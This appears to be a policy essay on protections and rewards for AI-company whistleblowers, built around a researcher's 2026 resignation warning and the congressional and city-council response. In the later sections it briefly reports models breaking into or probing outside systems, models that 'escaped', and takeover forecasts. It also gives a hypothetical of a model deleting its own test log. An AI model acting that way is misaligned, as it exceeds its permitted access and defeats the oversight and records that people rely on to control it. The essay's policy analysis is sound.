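The hotline research also warrants some caution because many of the reports in it concerned ordinary personnel matters, which a human resources department knows how to investigate. A frontier developer may receive only a handful of reports a year about dangerous models, too few to learn much from the totals.

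### What AI staff and outside experts think

AI staff may know too little about reporting channels to choose one. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* describes early results from the group's survey of people at frontier companies, who were "consistently unaware" of their rights and of how to report internally. One American respondent felt ill-informed about the company's procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another would not approach a regulator without knowing which agency or person to contact.

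The discomfort is understandable, because an employee who asks how the hotline works may seem to have something to report. If the company published its policy, she would not need to ask. The initiative gave no percentages for these early results, which also predate the staff notices that SB 53 requires.

A notice on a wall may not change much. The AI Whistleblower Initiative suggests a stricter standard, under which a company would have to show that 90% of a random sample of staff could correctly answer 80% of a set of real questions about their options. This test is sensible and inexpensive. It would also show where the law is too complicated for anyone to answer, which may be the case for a security engineer who wants to know whether SB 53 covers her.

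Knowing about the channel would not reduce the distrust of government that Ganz and Koch reported from the initiative's survey. The initiative wants agencies to hire technical staff or have the money to consult independent experts quickly. It also notes that some European countries offer potential whistleblowers independent advice on whether the law covers their concern.

Outside experts are more hopeful. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists to rate 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, biased decisions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Depending on the risk, between 66% and 75% agreed that whistleblower protections would effectively reduce it, and 99% thought the protections technically feasible. Support for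 sharing reports of safety incidents ranged from 70% to 91%.

The narrow range for whistleblower protections makes sense because an insider can report any kind of danger, whereas a filter on a model's outputs works better against some risks than others. Agreement on these protections was above the 60% mark in all four areas, but they were not among the three measures that stood out overall, probably because fewer experts included them in their preferred combination of measures. The experts seem to have regarded whistleblowing as a useful addition to audits and incident reports rather than a substitute for them.

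The more serious problem is that the experts had to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. AI staff doubt the last of these assumptions. Uuk and colleagues also acknowledge that industry was under-represented, with six people, or 7.9% of the sample. The study is good evidence that specialists like the idea of whistleblower protection, but not that a particular statute would work.

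### An employee's sum

Even a well-informed employee with a sympathetic regulator has to consider the cost. Suppose a safety tester is deciding whether to report a danger under the Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and makes these assumptions:

- she earns a $250,000 salary and $250,000 a year in shares;
- she holds $1 million in vested shares that she can't yet sell, and the company's share plan lets it cancel them;
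- there is a 50% chance that the company will dismiss her for reporting and cancel the shares;
- a judgment would take two years, during which she would earn nothing;
- she has a 20% chance of winning, which is generous given the Labor Department's record.

Dismissal would cost her $1 million in lost pay and $1 million in vested shares. She calculates her expected loss by subtracting a fifth of what a win would bring from that $2 million, then halving the result because dismissal is 50% likely. With no remedy, her expected loss is $1 million. This calculation leaves out tax, interest, legal fees and changes in the share price.

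| What she receives if she wins | Amount | Expected loss from reporting | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double back pay on salary only | $1 million | $900,000 | She can't break even |
| Double back pay on salary and shares | $2 million | $800,000 | 100% |
| The same, plus her vested shares returned | $3 million | $700,000 | 67% |

If double back pay covers only her salary, she ends up $1 million worse off even when she wins. Counting shares as well would help her a lot if she won, but it makes little difference when she is deciding whether to speak, because she probably won't win. If the case took longer, with a judgment after four years, and she found no work, her expected loss under the best of these remedies would rise from $700,000 to $1 million.

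Preventing retaliation is worth more to her than compensating her for it. If the threat of damages made her company half as likely to dismiss her, her expected loss in the salary-only case would fall from $900,000 to $450,000, which is lower than under any remedy in the table at the original odds of dismissal. This is a good argument for large penalties, even if few employees ever collect anything.

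The result also depends heavily on the employee's circumstances. A sought-after researcher who could find an equally well-paid job in three months, and whose vested shares were safe from the company, would face an expected loss of only about $60,000 before any remedy. Someone who would have to leave the country if she lost her job might refuse to report at any of these levels of expected loss. The calculation also leaves out the value of preventing harm, which is why most people would report, while the law mainly determines how much they have to give up to do so.

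### Paying for information

A reward could affect an employee's decision to report more than any of these remedies. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. In fiscal year 2024 it awarded $255 million to 47 people. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes a similar bill from the New York City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, that would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies part of the fines recovered.

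Suppose the tester has a 10% chance that her report leads to a fine and would receive a fifth of it. The fine would have to be $35 million to cover her expected loss of $700,000. SB 53's largest fine for a single violation is $1 million, so her share would be $200,000, worth only $20,000 at those odds. A fine of that size would also not meet the SEC's threshold. With a fine of $100 million, her share would be worth $2 million on average, $1.3 million more than her expected loss. A reward scheme therefore needs large fines, which most AI safety law in the United States doesn't have.

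The strongest evidence for rewards comes from health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds there, against 14% in other industries. Health care also differs in ways other than its rewards, but the gap is large. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied these lawsuits in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* and found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits and a larger share ending in settlement. That share should have fallen if money had attracted mainly hopeless claims.

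Rewards also help employees pay for lawyers. An employee who might win a share of $35 million can find a lawyer who doesn't charge in advance, and the SEC lets people report anonymously through a lawyer. For a tester who doesn't know whether her NDA allows her to speak, legal advice could matter more than the small chance of a payout.

Opponents worry about the quality of reports. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An office with a few AI specialists could not handle that volume, though it could presumably filter out tips from two prolific senders. British financial regulators advised against rewards in 2014, after finding no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures in the United States. The later research on health care and other fraud against the government weakens that objection.

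Financial rewards can also discourage people from reporting. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, gave more than 2,000 employees hypothetical cases of misconduct with different rewards and protections. Where people already felt a strong moral duty to report, a reward was often unnecessary and could be counterproductive. Many AI safety staff chose their jobs out of moral concern, so they may react the same way. A company would also readily accuse a paid witness of exaggerating the danger.

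For AI, the worst problem with paying whistleblowers a share of the fine is that the reward grows with the violation, which gives an employee a reason to wait while a small lapse becomes a large one. In a fraud case, a court may recover the money investors lose during the delay, but if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the harm may be irreversible. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay and can increase them for people who first reported through their company's own channel. An AI scheme should copy both rules.

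A share of fines does not help an employee whose report prevents harm without exposing a breach, because there is no fine to share. A fixed payment for information that officials find useful would help her more, as would income support while a retaliation claim is pending. Either would need public money and someone competent to judge what was useful. The case for a share of the penalty is reasonably strong for reports of serious violations.

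### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with no prospect of a reward, before any of his shares there had vested. He had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported the next day that his post on X had more than 115 million views. He still held OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if the public took his warning seriously.

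Most of what he wrote was opinion, including his judgement that neither company was acting responsibly. A month later he told the New York City Council that humanity would "more likely than not" lose control of AI on the current path. Nobody can check such a forecast in advance, although his work gave him better grounds for it than most people have. He acknowledged that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead.

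He also made factual claims, including that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Colleagues still working at Anthropic soon supported him under their own names. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes two of them, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) had reported that February on safety researchers leaving OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings, but support from current staff was new, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Their support confirmed that some insiders held these beliefs, but not that the beliefs were correct.

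Coxon's testimony on 5 October came closer to evidence. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that he said AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. If so, an official could ask each company what share of its code a person reviews and how often reviewers miss serious faults. But Coxon is not reported to have named a system, an incident or a document, so the official would have almost no specifics to start with.

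Two other former researchers testified remotely under subpoena. Daniel Kokotajlo said it "took days for OpenAI to find out" about the Hugging Face break-in. That claim is precise enough to check against OpenAI's logs, but he had left the company two years before the incident, so he can't have seen it from inside. Alex Turner knew first-hand how Google came to sign its Pentagon contract, but he had already published that account in July. His estimate of a one-in-three chance of an AI takeover was a forecast, like Coxon's.

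### What officials did next

Coxon's post immediately changed what politicians talked about. Solender reported within three days that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause on advanced AI and a special committee. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found the reaction broader than after earlier warnings from staff. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the Republicans who responded, mentioned a bill he was writing with the majority leader, John Thune. Work on that bill began before Coxon's post, since Thune had said in July that he had been working on it for some time.

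Legislation did not follow quickly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. On 29 September the White House and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord instead. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who brought such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility. An employee with a test log would have given that lawmaker evidence to examine, so the warning would not have rested only on the employee's credibility.

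The companies moved faster than Congress. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's post on X, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Lau and colleagues also list several admissions that month that models had broken into or probed outside systems, including US government websites in OpenAI's case. Those incidents gave executives a reason to act even without the post, though Coxon's warning probably made it harder for them to treat each one as an isolated fault.

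The New York City Council held its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022 and considered ten AI bills. Council Speaker Julie Menin asked staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the worst-case risk, and none could. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) quotes OpenAI's representative as saying that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because no such risk was acceptable. The companies answered publicly, but the hearing produced little new information about their models.

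The council hearing may have encouraged people with information to disclose it. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Menin invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". The subpoenas could also help witnesses, since courts are generally reluctant to enforce an NDA against someone whom the law compels to testify.

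### Warnings and evidence

If a researcher says only that her company's models deceive their testers, the claim may be true and important, but an official won't know what to do next. She could instead say that on 3 March a particular model deleted part of its log during a security test, that her manager left this out of the published report, and that she has a copy of the log. The official would then know which record to demand and whom to question, and could find out within days if she was wrong.

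The two researchers need different protections. The one who gives a general warning reveals little or nothing confidential, so she mainly needs a contract without a non-disparagement clause and enough money to live on. Coxon could give his warning without relying on a whistleblower statute. The researcher with the log needs a law that overrides her NDA, a ban on retaliation and a recipient who can read what she sends. She will probably also attract much less attention, which helps if she wants to keep her job.

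The other departures that autumn differed in whether they offered evidence or mainly a judgement. Andreas Kirsch's objection to Google's oversight of classified military work was largely a judgement about policy. Sofia Liguori also left Google DeepMind for moral reasons, but she published a non-disparagement clause, which was evidence that anyone could read. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and what they disclosed, if anything, remains in dispute.

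A public warning can make evidence more useful by persuading officials to look for it. The New York Times reported on the ignored OpenAI emails three weeks after Coxon resigned, when Congress was already paying attention. House Democrats soon cited the exchange in their letter to Sam Altman, which gave them something specific to ask about, but the emails became public only after the models had escaped. Whoever showed them to the newspaper took a risk that neither SB 53 nor the federal bills would protect against.
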